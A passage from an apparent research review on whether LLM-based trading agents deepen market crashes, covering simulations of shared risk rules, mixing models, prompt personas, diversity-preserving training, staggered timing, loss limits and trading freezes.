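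The main result also depends on what the agents can do. Kohli's agents make modest adjustments around a fixed allocation to shares, so their opinions can't easily lead them to leave the market. Wang and Saxena's agents can sell everything at once, and their market has only one stock, so there is nothing else to buy. In that market, a shared opinion has the same effect as a shared risk rule.

Opinions do matter in Kohli's model when they concern every share at once. In one test, all the agents read the news too pessimistically for five days, and the market fell about 1.2% further than it otherwise would have. This is closer to a real crash, where one misjudgment can affect nearly every share. Kohli's finding that rules matter more than opinions is therefore strongest for ordinary disagreements about which companies to own.

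DeepSeek's selling doesn't fit neatly into either category. It sold after a loss in eight of nine cases, much as a stop-loss limit would, although no outside rule required it to. Even if a developer removed every automatic risk rule, the agents could still behave as if they had one.

### Replays of seven market falls

Kohli also took the actual daily returns of the 20 companies during seven periods of market stress and added agents that owned 10% of the market. The third column below shows how much the agents changed the fall from peak to trough, with 95% margins of error.

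| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) | Agents' largest effect along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, failure of LTCM | 25.3% | +2.5 (±0.6) | 5.6% |
| 2000–01, technology shares | 26.3% | +1.1 (±0.8) | 3.5% |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 (±0.3) | 6.0% |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +1.8 (±0.4) | 3.4% |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +0.9 (±1.5) | 3.1% |
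| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | +8.6 (±1.1) | 9.4% |
| 2022, falling market | 17.8% | −0.2 (±1.0) | 2.1% |

The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points, from about 40% to about 48%. Volatility rose so quickly that their rules made them sell while prices were still falling. In 2008 the agents also pushed prices well below where they would otherwise have been, but early in the decline. As volatility eased, the same rules made them buy again before the market reached its lowest point, so the low was slightly less deep.

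Falling volatility is one of the few ways risk rules bring buyers back. If an agent has a volatility target of 12% and measured volatility drops from 24% to 16%, it can raise its holding from half of its full position to three-quarters. But it buys because the market is calmer, not because shares are cheap. In a fast crash, prices may be lowest when volatility is highest, and the rule keeps the agent from buying then.

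The replays probably don't give a good estimate of the effect agents would have had in those years. The historical returns already include forced selling, such as by LTCM and its imitators in 1998. Kohli treats those returns as changes in fundamental value and adds the agents' trades to them. The agents' net effect would have been smaller if they had replaced some of the investors who actually sold. It could have been larger if other investors had copied the agents or traded ahead of them.

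### The buyers that the simulations assume

Wang and Saxena's value traders are ideal buyers. They are certain that the share is worth $100, act every second and never run out of money. At $82, they buy 1,440 shares a second for about $118,000. When the price falls, they don't lose clients, as the arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model do, or face margin calls, as the speculators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's do.

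The strength of these buyers matters at least as much as the presence of agents.

| Value traders' demand | Deepest fall without agents | Deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| As in the main test | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Twice as strong | 4.6% | 8.6% |

Halving the value traders' demand does slightly more damage than adding 400 DeepSeek agents. Without any value traders, the larger outside sale would lower the price by $88 (220,000 × $0.0004) even if the price impact never rose, and nothing would bring the price back up. Everyone could still sell in the simulation, because its price formula doesn't require a buyer for each order.

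Kohli's model represents buyers only by having the market absorb 5% of outstanding sales each day. These buyers offer worse prices as volatility rises, but they always return. Kohli acknowledges that real liquidity providers might anticipate the agents' trades and either soften the sell-off or sell ahead of it.

One of Kohli's robustness tests shows that the results depend on this steady return. When market stress could make each day's sales up to twice as damaging, the tail loss rose to 2.47%. When it could make them up to three times as damaging, one of the three simulated markets collapsed, and the agents' effect on prices grew without limit. So the finding that the market has no critical share holds only if liquidity providers don't retreat too far.

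Other simulations let liquidity shrink in a crash but also build in a source of buyers. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) models a market maker that reduces its bids to as little as a quarter of their usual size but never withdraws them completely. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) models market makers that cancel all their orders once volatility passes a threshold, which is different for each market maker. The recovery then depends on a separate group of contrarian traders designed to buy after deep falls.

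Liquidity providers may be less helpful if they are themselves learning agents. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) describes a market in which a trader has to complete a large order and the market makers learn how to set their prices. When no better-informed trader is present, the market makers can learn to quote extreme prices, because the trader with the large order must accept them. Simulations with a fixed supply of liquidity can't produce this outcome.

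In one experiment from *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), 24 agents running on six language models traded only with one another for 30 periods, and prices stayed at or near fundamental value. This shows that such agents can agree on a reasonable price when nothing goes wrong, but not what they would do if some of them suddenly had to sell.

The results from Kohli and from Wang and Saxena are good evidence that AI agents can add to a fall when they sell after losses or follow the same risk rules. Neither study tests a market in which similar agents are the only possible buyers, and the results are weak evidence about how far prices would drop. The fall could be deeper than in the simulations if real value traders run out of money, or shallower if a large discount attracts new buyers, as it did in 1987 when companies bought back their own shares.

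In Wang and Saxena's market, the models' instructions allowed each agent to own up to 600 shares, so an agent that already had 300 could buy 300 more. By a rough calculation, absorbing the larger outside sale of 220,000 shares without outside buyers would take 734 such agents, each with close to $30,000 in spare cash. They would all have to buy while losing money on the shares they already owned. In that situation, DeepSeek usually sold after a sharp fall, and Gemini sometimes did.

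## Whether different models, training or prompts bring back buyers

When agents running on one model sell in a crash, agents running on other models might buy. Owners can also vary the prompts, and developers can train models to keep their answers varied. In experiments so far, these measures have mostly reduced the number of sellers and seldom added buyers. The wording of a news item can also change which models trade.

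### Mixing models from different developers

Wang and Saxena repeated their simulation with 400 agents divided among Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini. In the larger outside sale, the price fell 12.8%, compared with 17.3% when all 400 agents ran on DeepSeek. The improvement came from replacing two-thirds of the DeepSeek agents with agents that sold less, rather than from variety itself. The falls in the three single-model markets (9.2%, 17.3% and 10.8%) average 12.4%, so the mixed market did no better than that average. Adding the other two models to a market of only Luna agents, which don't trade on price changes, would have made the fall deeper.

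Experiments on bubbles support the same conclusion. In several of the two-model markets in *Dissecting AI Trading*, the pricing error was between those of the two single-model markets. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a market of six agents, each on a different model. When trading only with copies of themselves, most of the models either always produced a bubble or never did. Only two of the six were prone to bubbles, but the mixed market produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs. Mixing models made the outcome harder to predict and did not reliably improve it.

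The six agents' forecasting errors also overlapped. Their shared error made up 41% of their average squared error, compared with about one-sixth (17%) if their errors had been unrelated and equally large.

Mixing models did little to prevent a price drop after a false report of an accounting investigation, because all three of Wang and Saxena's models tend to sell on such news. With 200 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs, the same as with DeepSeek alone. With 400 agents, it fell that far in every run.

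Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets, and the models' decisions sometimes differed. All three models always sold after a fake company press release from 2000. After a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 90%. Luna held in 98% of its decisions on this report and a similar hoax from 2013, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. But a mixed group of 400 agents would still include about 267 using DeepSeek or Gemini, and 300 agents using either model were enough to cause a crash in every run.

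Mixing makes forecasts more independent. It was the most effective remedy that Begin and colleagues tested in their prediction market. It reduced the correlation between forecasters' errors from 0.68 to 0.40, so ten forecasters count as about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4.

Kohli finds a similar limit for agents that manage savings. Their opinions are now equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, and this would rise to 3.5 if clients were spread across a very large number of providers. It can't rise further because Kohli assumes that 48% of the variation in the models' opinions is common to all providers.

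Spreading clients evenly over ten providers changed the market's tail loss by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. This is consistent with Kohli's earlier result that shared risk rules, rather than shared opinions, cause most market-wide selling. Spreading clients out also did not measurably hurt them, but Kohli's providers are all equally good by design, whereas a real client might have to switch to a worse model.

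The strongest argument for mixing providers is that one may fail. Kohli simulated a provider whose models read the news too pessimistically for five days.

| Share of agents using the faulty provider | Further fall in the market |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

When an error affects only one of ten equal providers, the other nine-tenths of the agents don't make it, so some of them could buy if they had the money. When the same error affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether clients were concentrated or spread evenly across providers.

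*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* explains the difference by splitting the part of an agent's trade that isn't a response to mispricing into effects of its model family, effects of conditions that all agents share, and effects specific to that agent. Mixing model families lets the family effects offset each other, but it doesn't change the effects of shared conditions, such as every agent reading the same false story or running out of cash at the same time.

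### Models that are present but do not trade

A market can contain many models and still receive most of its orders from one of them. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, distinguish the models installed in a group of agents from the models that actually place orders. A family's share of orders is

its share of agents × its participation rate ÷ the average participation rate,

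where the participation rate is the fraction of its agents that trade instead of holding.

Their simulated markets had 15 agents, five each on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The agents had different amounts of cash, different holdings and one of four mandates, such as preserving capital or trading opportunistically. After a few quiet rounds, the agents read that a company was cutting a fifth of its workforce. The cuts would lower its costs and make its cash last longer, but also eliminate one of its three product development teams.

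In half of the markets, the agents received only the facts. In the other half, they received a longer version that explained the consequences and added that some traders were buying and others selling. The table combines 30 markets with each version, so each family had 150 chances to trade per version.

| Model family | Participation, facts only | Orders, facts only | Participation, longer version | Orders, longer version |
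|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 21 buys, 0 sells | 74.7% | 112 buys, 0 sells |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 5 buys, 67 sells | 40.0% | 9 buys, 51 sells |
| Llama | 18.0% | 7 buys, 20 sells | 15.3% | 4 buys, 19 sells |

Mistral's share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it ran a third of the agents in both cases. The group went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells. The longer text brought in buyers without any change of model. These potential buyers were already in the market and had money, but most of them held when given the plain version.

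Rewording can change which models trade without much changing the balance of buying and selling. In another test, the company issued new shares, increasing its share count by about 30%. With the facts alone, Qwen placed 3% of orders and Llama placed 79%. When an interpretation and traders' reactions were added, Qwen placed 51% and Llama 18%. Sells exceeded buys by 26 in the first version and by 29 in the second. Mistral bought more and Llama sold less, which almost exactly offset Qwen's new selling.

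Li and Bandyopadhyay also ran the longer version of the share-issue test in markets with only one model family. In 30 Mistral-only markets, agents placed 159 buy orders and no sell orders in the three rounds starting with the announcement. In 30 Qwen-only markets, they placed 215 sell orders and no buy orders. Only four of the 30 mixed markets had all their orders on one side. This is good evidence that different models can take opposite sides of a trade, at least when they disagree about the news and both decide to act.

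An agent's decision to hold may also hide its opinion. After the share issue, the Mistral agents placed only buy orders, but seven of the ten explanations for holding that a reviewer read were pessimistic about the shares. The pessimistic agents apparently stayed out instead of selling, so someone looking only at the orders would think all the Mistral agents were optimistic.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a larger, preregistered study, fixing the texts, sample size and main test before seeing the results. It used six new events, including a customer contract, a patent license and the sale of a division. Both versions of each announcement contained the same three factual sentences. One version added a sentence calling one fact favorable and another calling a different fact unfavorable. Each event had 1,500 pairs of markets, and a replication of the same size used independently worded texts.

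The main test was whether the added sentences changed the families' shares of orders in at least one event. A score of 20 was enough to reject no change at the 5% level, and the scores exceeded 10²⁵ in both samples. Scores this high reflect the number of markets as well as the size of the effect. On average, the added sentences shifted 21% of orders between families in the main sample and 14% in the replication.

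The families that gained were much less consistent, with the same families gaining and losing in both samples for only three of the six events. In the sale of a division, for example, Qwen gained 18 percentage points in the main sample and 21 in the replication. For the operating permit, the added sentences shifted 29% of orders in the main sample but only 3% in the replication. So a firm couldn't use these results to choose a model that would stay active when others withdrew.

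The fall in buying matters more in a market short of buyers. The balanced pair of opinions reduced average buy orders per market from 4.6 to 1.3, while sell orders rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.4. In the replication, buy orders fell from 3.5 to 1.5. The share of Mistral agents that traded fell from 57% to about 24% in the main sample, and the other two families also traded less. All three families reduced their net buying on average, so using three families gave little protection.

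Traders read far more commentary in a crash than two short sentences. If that commentary affects agents the same way, potential buyers may hold instead of buying when sellers most need them. The study doesn't establish this, because its prices weren't falling before the announcements. The shares also had no known fundamental value, so nobody can say which orders were sensible. The version with opinions was longer, and Li and Bandyopadhyay didn't test whether neutral extra sentences would have had the same effect. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers set in training), and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

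### Personas and other prompts

Prompts are easier to change than models. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to each agent's prompt describing its owner as one of five kinds of investor: a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader who follows recent price moves, a value investor, a conservative retiree or a day trader. After the false report of an investigation, the share of cases in which agents sold fell from 100% to 67% for DeepSeek and from 77% to 53% for Luna. Agents acting for buy-and-hold savers and value investors mostly held their shares.

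With 200 DeepSeek agents, this reduced crashes from about 92% of runs to 4%, but with 400 agents, every run still crashed. Two-thirds of 200 is about 134 sellers. In the original tests, where all agents had the same prompt, 100 agents caused a crash in 2% of runs and 150 in 30%. Two-thirds of 400 is about 268 sellers, well above the 200 that nearly always caused a crash. The personas thus raised the number of agents needed for a crash by removing some sellers, but they didn't bring in enough buyers to absorb what the others sold.

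The momentum traders also added sellers. Giving 400 Luna agents the five personas deepened the fall in the larger outside sale from 9.2% to 12.7%. The smaller outside sale had never caused a crash among Luna agents before, but with the personas it did in every run. Among DeepSeek agents, the personas reduced the fall in the larger sale from 17.3% to 14.1% but increased it in the smaller one from 6.6% to 7.9%.

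Whether personas help therefore depends on who would otherwise be trading. They add variety, but some of them sell because the price is falling. Real owners also choose their agents' instructions, and after a long rise in prices many might tell their agents to follow the trend.

Some changes to prompts hardly matter. Wang and Saxena tried a prompt modeled on a trading firm, in which analysts summarize the market and a risk manager urges the trader to protect capital. They also replaced the headline about an accounting investigation with one about a lower profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of headline and prompt, and Luna sold in at least 20.

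Mandates can also keep potential buyers out of the market. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's first share-issue test, Mistral agents with a mandate to preserve capital had 51 chances to trade after the announcement and took none. Those told to trade opportunistically bought in 26 of 41 cases and never sold. A cautious mandate may suit the owner, but in this case it removed only buyers.

Kohli tested a related measure that gave each client's circumstances more weight in the agent's opinions. Among agents that acted strongly on their opinions, this reduced the distortion of one share's price relative to others by 15%. But it raised the tail loss for the whole market by 17%, because in Kohli's model, price pressures from switching between shares partly absorb market-wide selling. Clients still benefited from the more personal advice, so it may be worthwhile even though it doesn't protect the market.

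### Training that preserves variety

Prompts have to work with whatever variety preference tuning has left in a model. This tuning uses a reward, a score for how highly people or other models would rate an answer. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, maximizing the reward alone makes the answers collapse towards the highest-rated one. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, the ideal probability of each answer is proportional to

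original probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model's copies start out equally likely to recommend buying or selling a fallen share, and raters slightly prefer the cautious answer, scoring selling 1.0 and buying 0.8. If β is 0.1, selling becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as buying, so about 88% of the copies recommend it. If β is 0.05, about 98% do. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead nearly all the copies to recommend selling, even though no one has shown that selling is the better choice.

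Diverse Preference Optimization changes which answers the model learns from:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A scoring system rates their quality, and another measure shows how unusual each one is.
3. The developer takes the most unusual answer from the good ones and the most common answer from the poor ones.
4. Tuning makes the first of these more likely and the second less likely.

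In the trading example, a well-argued recommendation to buy could become the preferred answer because few copies had given it. The method needs the quality score because foolish recommendations can also be unusual. If the score reflects a common bias against buying when prices fall, the method will reject recommendations to buy before variety can count in their favour.

Two similar methods deal with other ways of losing variety. According to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), some versions of preference tuning treat two almost equally good answers as a tie instead of choosing an arbitrary winner. Direct Diversity Optimization itself, which is for agents that make a series of decisions, compares different actions taken from the same situation and keeps several that led to success. A trading agent might learn that buying at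 once and buying in stages had both worked after similar falls, so its copies wouldn't all spend their cash in the first hour.

Training agents on different data might also bring back buyers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of tuning. The same tuning method left different amounts of variety in their output, depending on the data used earlier. The loss was in the model itself and wasn't caused by writing out its reasoning, so telling an agent to answer without reasoning wouldn't restore the variety.

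That study measured how much one model's answers vary, not how much two models differ. Two developers' models could each give varied answers and still have the same average assessment of a falling share. To make the averages differ, the developers would need data that lead to different judgments, such as private records of past trades. Giving agents separate news sources is easier, and in Song's experiment, agents with no documents in common acted almost independently.

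A developer could also train a group of models to make opposite mistakes, a technique called negative correlation learning. It relies on a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

Suppose three agents value a $100 share at $85, $95 and $120. They are all wrong, but their average is $100. If they all value it at $90, their typical error is smaller, but the average is off by $10. Training rewards each model for being accurate and for being far from the group's average, which can make the group more accurate while making the individual models less accurate.

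In a large group, negative correlation can do little more than cancel the shared error, because the average correlation among N agents can't be lower than −1 ÷ (N − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 agents. The method also requires the right answers for training, which a developer has for past share prices but not for the next crash. Developers would have to train their models together too, which competitors have little reason to do.

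In reinforcement learning, developers can train a population of policies and give each one a bonus for acting differently from the rest. Without a minimum standard of performance, some policies may earn the bonus by trading at odd times or losing money in unusual ways. Aldridge and colleagues produced three distinct kinds of trader by changing the reward, but none bought dependably in a crash. A bonus for variety would need to apply to what the policies do when prices fall.

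Researchers have tried mixed models, personas, added noise and different rewards in simulated markets. The closest test of tuning is probably Begin and colleagues' comparison of models before and after preference tuning, but it used factual questions rather than falling share prices. No one seems to have published a market-crash test of diversity-aware tuning, negatively correlated models or populations trained to differ. Ross and colleagues list training for varied behavior as an open question.

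### Random variety and buying below value

Agents' trades can vary by chance, for instance if some agents buy and others sell regardless of the price. Their orders may offset each other, but they don't absorb an outside seller's shares, because the agents don't buy more as the discount grows.

Kohli's tests suggest randomness may even make matters worse. When Kohli added random noise twice as large as the normal variation in each agent's opinions, clients' annual trading rose from about one to eleven times the value of their portfolios. Their risk-adjusted return fell by 2.26 percentage points a year, largely because of trading costs, and the market's tail loss rose by 12%.

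Wang and Saxena's value traders, by contrast, buy 80 more shares a second for each extra dollar of discount. With 400 DeepSeek agents, doubling the value traders' demand halved the price fall. This helped much more than mixing three models, but it also takes much more money. If the discount averaged $7 over the five minutes of the outside sale, the additional value traders would buy 168,000 shares for nearly $16 million.

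A minority of agents that values the share correctly can raise the price, but its capital limits how much. In an earlier example, 100 free agents wrongly valued a $100 share at $90, so a fund's 5,000 shares sold at $89.50. Suppose 20 of those agents run on another model and value the share at $100. If they have enough money, they raise the price to $91.50, but each has to buy 850 shares for almost $78,000. If each has only $30,000, they can't buy that many shares, and the price reaches only about $90.20.

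A developer could train agents for this role. The training market would include some falls caused by forced sales and others caused by real bad news, and agents would see only what a trader would have seen at the time. The developer would score each purchase against what the share later turned out to be worth, not against the next day's price. Agents would also need to practice on comments like those that misled Ross and colleagues' agents.

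Such agents could share a new mistake. If they all trained on the same simulated crashes, they might buy at the same discount and run out of cash together, or all mistake a failing bank for a bargain. The most useful agents would all buy when the price is below their estimate of value, but would make that estimate in different ways. In the earlier example of 100 agents whose estimates are typically off by $10, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the typical error of their average from about $7 to $4.60. That would help only if the change in training didn't make each agent's estimates much worse.

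### Why firms might choose the same model

A firm that uses a less popular model bears any disadvantage itself, while much of the benefit goes to others. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, since each firm wants the most capable model even if the market would work better with more variety. They cite a 2021 proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that decision-makers can be worse off overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. They also cite Wagner's 2010 work on banks, part of the research on how institutions that each look well diversified can be vulnerable to the same shock.

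Li and Bandyopadhyay give a numerical example in which prices become less accurate even though each trader's model becomes more accurate. The market contains model-based traders and some outside investors. When the model-based traders are split equally among three models with unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, the average squared pricing error is 0.25. If they all switch to one better model with an error variance of 0.5, the pricing error rises to 0.34.

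This result depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If the three models' errors have a correlation of 0.48, the figure Kohli uses for models from different providers, the same formula gives a pricing error of 0.43 for the mixture, and the single better model produces the more accurate price. To match a mixture of three, one model would need a typical error 42% smaller than the others' if the errors were unrelated, but only 19% smaller with a correlation of 0.48. Forcing firms to use weaker models could therefore make prices less accurate if those models mostly share the leading model's mistakes.

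Using the same model as other firms is also convenient. According to Wang and Saxena, the most widely used academic trading design now runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by default. Firms may also feel safer with a popular model, because clients are less likely to leave after a loss that everyone else suffered.

Profit, however, gives firms a reason to use different strategies. When many traders follow the same strategy, they compete for the same bargains and each earns less. In the earlier market of 100 agents, if all of them can buy the fund's 5,000 shares, each gains the equivalent of $12.50 after allowing for risk. If only 20 can buy, each gains $312.50, or 25 times as much. A firm whose agents still buy when most others withdraw would earn an unusually high return, as Nagel found for traders who provided liquidity when volatility was high.

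But crashes are rare. If a sale like this happened on one day in 1,000, the $312.50 would average about 31 cents a day. A firm would not make its agent different if doing so cost more than that in ordinary trading. Like the hedge funds of August 2007, the firm might also not know how many competitors had already had the same idea.

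## Spreading out timing, limits and orders

Agents that run on the same model can still trade at different times, in smaller orders and under different loss limits. A broker or app developer can arrange this without changing the model, which is easier than persuading firms to use less popular models. In simulations, some of these changes prevent most of the damage the agents would otherwise do. But these changes mostly slow or stop sales, and a few also stop agents from buying.

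### Agents on different clocks

In the main version of their simulation, Wang and Saxena let every agent decide once every 240 seconds. They then changed the timing and the size of the orders. The table shows the results for agents that copy DeepSeek's decisions. A crash is a fall of at least 5%.

| How the agents trade | Runs that crash after a false report, 200 agents | Same, 400 agents | Deepest fall in the larger outside sale, 400 agents |
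|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Decide every 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Decide every 240 seconds | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each has its own cycle, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Split each sale into two orders | 13% to 17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Split each sale into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |

Faster agents do more harm because the value traders have less time to buy. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within 60 seconds, they add 2,000 shares a second to the 733 from the outside sale. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount, so they would absorb all 2,733 at a discount of about $34, which is close to the simulated fall.

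Giving each agent its own cycle spreads out the sales, but by a rough calculation, 400 agents still sell about 500 shares a second in the first minute after the false report, because the quickest agents all act then. The pace drops to about 360 a second after two minutes and 200 after four, whereas agents on a common 240-second cycle keep selling 500 a second for the full four minutes. With 600 agents, the first minute of selling is usually enough to cause a crash, and the market crashes in 97% of runs.

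Outside events can also make agents on separate schedules trade at the same time. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* studied 200 agents that traded simulated money at real market prices for seven days in October 2026. Five agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, with no way to communicate, bought the same stock at the same price in the same second when the market opened.

Different starting times didn't lead those agents to different decisions either. Each morning the platform started at most nine of each model's 50 agents at once. Among agents that couldn't communicate, pairs that started at least 7 to 30 minutes apart (depending on the model) made a matching trade 3.3 percentage points less often than pairs that started within a minute of each other, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

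A developer who wants random delays should generate them in ordinary code instead of asking the model for them. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four copies of a model decide separately whether to take part in a task. Ideally, a third would take part. Each prompt contained an identification number, and GPT-6 Sol tended to take part if the number fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When all four copies saw the same number, they made the same choice in 91% of groups, compared with 19% for independent choices. When they were told to choose at random and independently, 61% of groups were still unanimous.

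Trading agents that all read the same order number or time stamp might pick the same "random" delay. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 always gave the same answer when asked for a random whole number between −10 and 10. But when Ezaki and colleagues gave each copy of a model its own random number, three models used it correctly in all 768 answers.

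### Smaller orders

An agent that splits its sale into four orders of 75 shares gives the value traders time to buy between orders. Small orders also reach the market more evenly than blocks of 300, which sometimes arrive in bunches. Splitting the sales prevents a crash with 200 agents, but with 400 agents the market still crashes in every run after the false report.

With that many agents, the orders overlap. If each agent spaces its four orders evenly over 240 seconds, late agents place their first orders while early agents are placing their last. For about a minute, 400 agents still sell 500 shares a second. Splitting orders raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but every agent sells its whole position within minutes.

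### Halting an agent or selling its shares

A loss limit can either stop an agent from trading or make it sell. These responses have opposite effects on the market, though they may look equally cautious to the agent's owner.

Wang and Saxena tested a limit that stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, or about $900. They combined it with a cap of 300 shares per agent. They also tested a freeze that blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within one minute. In their market, a fall of very roughly 20 cents is enough, so two agents selling at nearly the same moment could trigger the freeze.

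| Controls on 400 DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall, false report | Deepest fall, smaller outside sale | Deepest fall, larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that halts, with share cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The loss limit is less effective after a false report because many agents sell before they have lost anything. The first sharp drop triggers the freeze, which holds back the orders that would have followed.

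When the 3% limit made agents sell instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The agents all started with shares at about $100, so their limits were all near $97. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each in the same second, the price falls by $48 even at the calm-day price impact, and the impact rises as the market becomes more volatile. Adding the freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The size of the collapse is partly an artifact of the simulation, which lets agents sell without finding a buyer, but the chain of sales setting off more sales doesn't depend on that.

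To test whether halting an agent traps its owner in a failing company, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the loss limit and the freeze, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. A company that goes on to lose most of its value would be a harder test.

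These controls have to run outside the model, because an agent that needs four minutes to decide can't stop itself in time. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic trading designs, and none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In the most widely used design, the model writes a stop-loss price into its report, but nothing acts on it.

### Different rules for different clients

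Agents that manage savings may have to sell after some losses, because volatility targets and drawdown rules exist to protect clients. Kohli therefore keeps these rules but varies their settings and slows down the sales.

Suppose every agent has a volatility target of 12% and $100 in shares. If measured volatility rises from 12% to 16%, each agent sells $25 of shares. If instead a third of the agents have a target of 8%, a third 12% and a third 16%, the first group already holds less and sells about $17, the second sells $25 and the third sells nothing, for an average of about $14 per agent. Agents can also measure volatility over different periods, so that some respond within days and others within weeks.

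Varying the rules in this way reduced the tail loss by 52%. Spreading each trade over five days reduced it by 24%, and over ten days by 36%. Because the tail loss measures price falls over only five days, part of the ten-day reduction probably comes from prices falling more slowly rather than falling less. A third measure, the participation breaker, takes effect when the agents' combined trades exceed 20% of a normal day's volume and limits them to 10%. By itself, it reduced the tail loss by 35% and was active on 15% of days.

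Together, the three measures reduced the tail loss by 63% (±4 percentage points) at no measurable cost to clients. With all three in place, the breaker was active on only 0.7% of days. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with these measures, the agents deepened it by 2.5 percentage points instead of 8.6, although the margin of error on the 2.5 is about as large.

The best measure depends on which type of rule the agents use. Kohli ran separate simulations for each type, in which every agent used that type of rule and agents held 10% of the market.

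| Measure | Change in tail loss, volatility targets | Change in tail loss, drawdown rules |
|---|---|---|
| Varied settings | −65% (±20) | −8% (±12) |
| Trades spread over five days | −19% (±14) | −34% (±17) |

A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Variance depends on squared price changes, so a sale that lowers the price by 4% in one day adds 16 units, while four daily falls of 1% add only four. Slower selling should therefore reduce further sales by agents with volatility targets, but not by agents with drawdown rules, because the total loss is about 4% either way.

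In the full simulation, however, most of the volatility comes from outside the group of agents. Every agent measures it even if the others sell slowly, so varying how they respond is more useful. Drawdown rules cause large sales because each one halves a position. If the agents sell in stages, other investors absorb some of the shares between stages, so the total loss is smaller and fewer clients reach their own limits. Varying the drawdown limit adds little because clients already hold different proportions of shares. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% when the market falls about 17%, while a client with 60% in shares loses that much only when it falls 25%.

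Adding random noise to the agents' opinions doesn't stop them from selling together. Independent noise averages out across thousands of clients, and it doesn't change the volatility or the losses that the agents' rules respond to. In Kohli's tests, such noise raised both trading costs and the tail loss.

Varying the agents' limits also doesn't spread out sales that no rule requires. In the groups of live agents that could exchange messages, *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* counted 314 sales within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock. Only 37 of them came from stop orders, and the agents decided on the rest.

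### Fewer sellers, but no new buyers

With both controls in place, the larger outside sale still lowers the price by 9.2%, the same as it would without any agents. The controls remove the agents' selling but add no buyers for the original seller. Likewise, in the earlier example of a fund selling to 100 identical agents, stopping 80 of them from selling still left the discount five times as large as if they had bought.

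Fewer forced sales can help buyers indirectly. An agent with a volatility target of 16% doesn't have to sell when volatility reaches 16%, so it can still use any cash it has to buy shares. It will buy only if its model estimates that they are underpriced, and neither simulation gives agents a new reason to buy.

To limit the price fall in the larger outside sale to 5%, the value traders would buy 400 shares a second and other buyers would have to buy the remaining 333. Over five minutes, those other buyers would need to buy 100,000 shares, worth nearly $10 million.

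Lu and colleagues compare the two interventions in simulated crashes. One halves a leveraged trader's position shortly before the shock, while market makers are still offering to buy plenty of shares. The other posts a standing bid throughout the crash. Which works better depends on whether forced sales or retreating market makers cause more of the damage. Given a description of the market, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the better intervention in 30 of 48 cases, and in 37 after it could run experiments.

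### Limits that leave room to buy

Controls designed to stop sales can stop purchases too. Gemini's agents sometimes buy after a fall, and their own trades often triggered the freeze. In a calm hour, the freeze halted 400 of them 2.4 times on average, for ten minutes each time. With both the freeze and the hard limits, their trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour.

The share cap was part of the problem. Each agent started with 300 shares, so under a cap of 300 it could sell but not add to its position. When Wang and Saxena raised the cap to 600, trading returned to 9.8% an hour. The deepest falls under the hard limits changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the tighter cap had not made the market noticeably safer.

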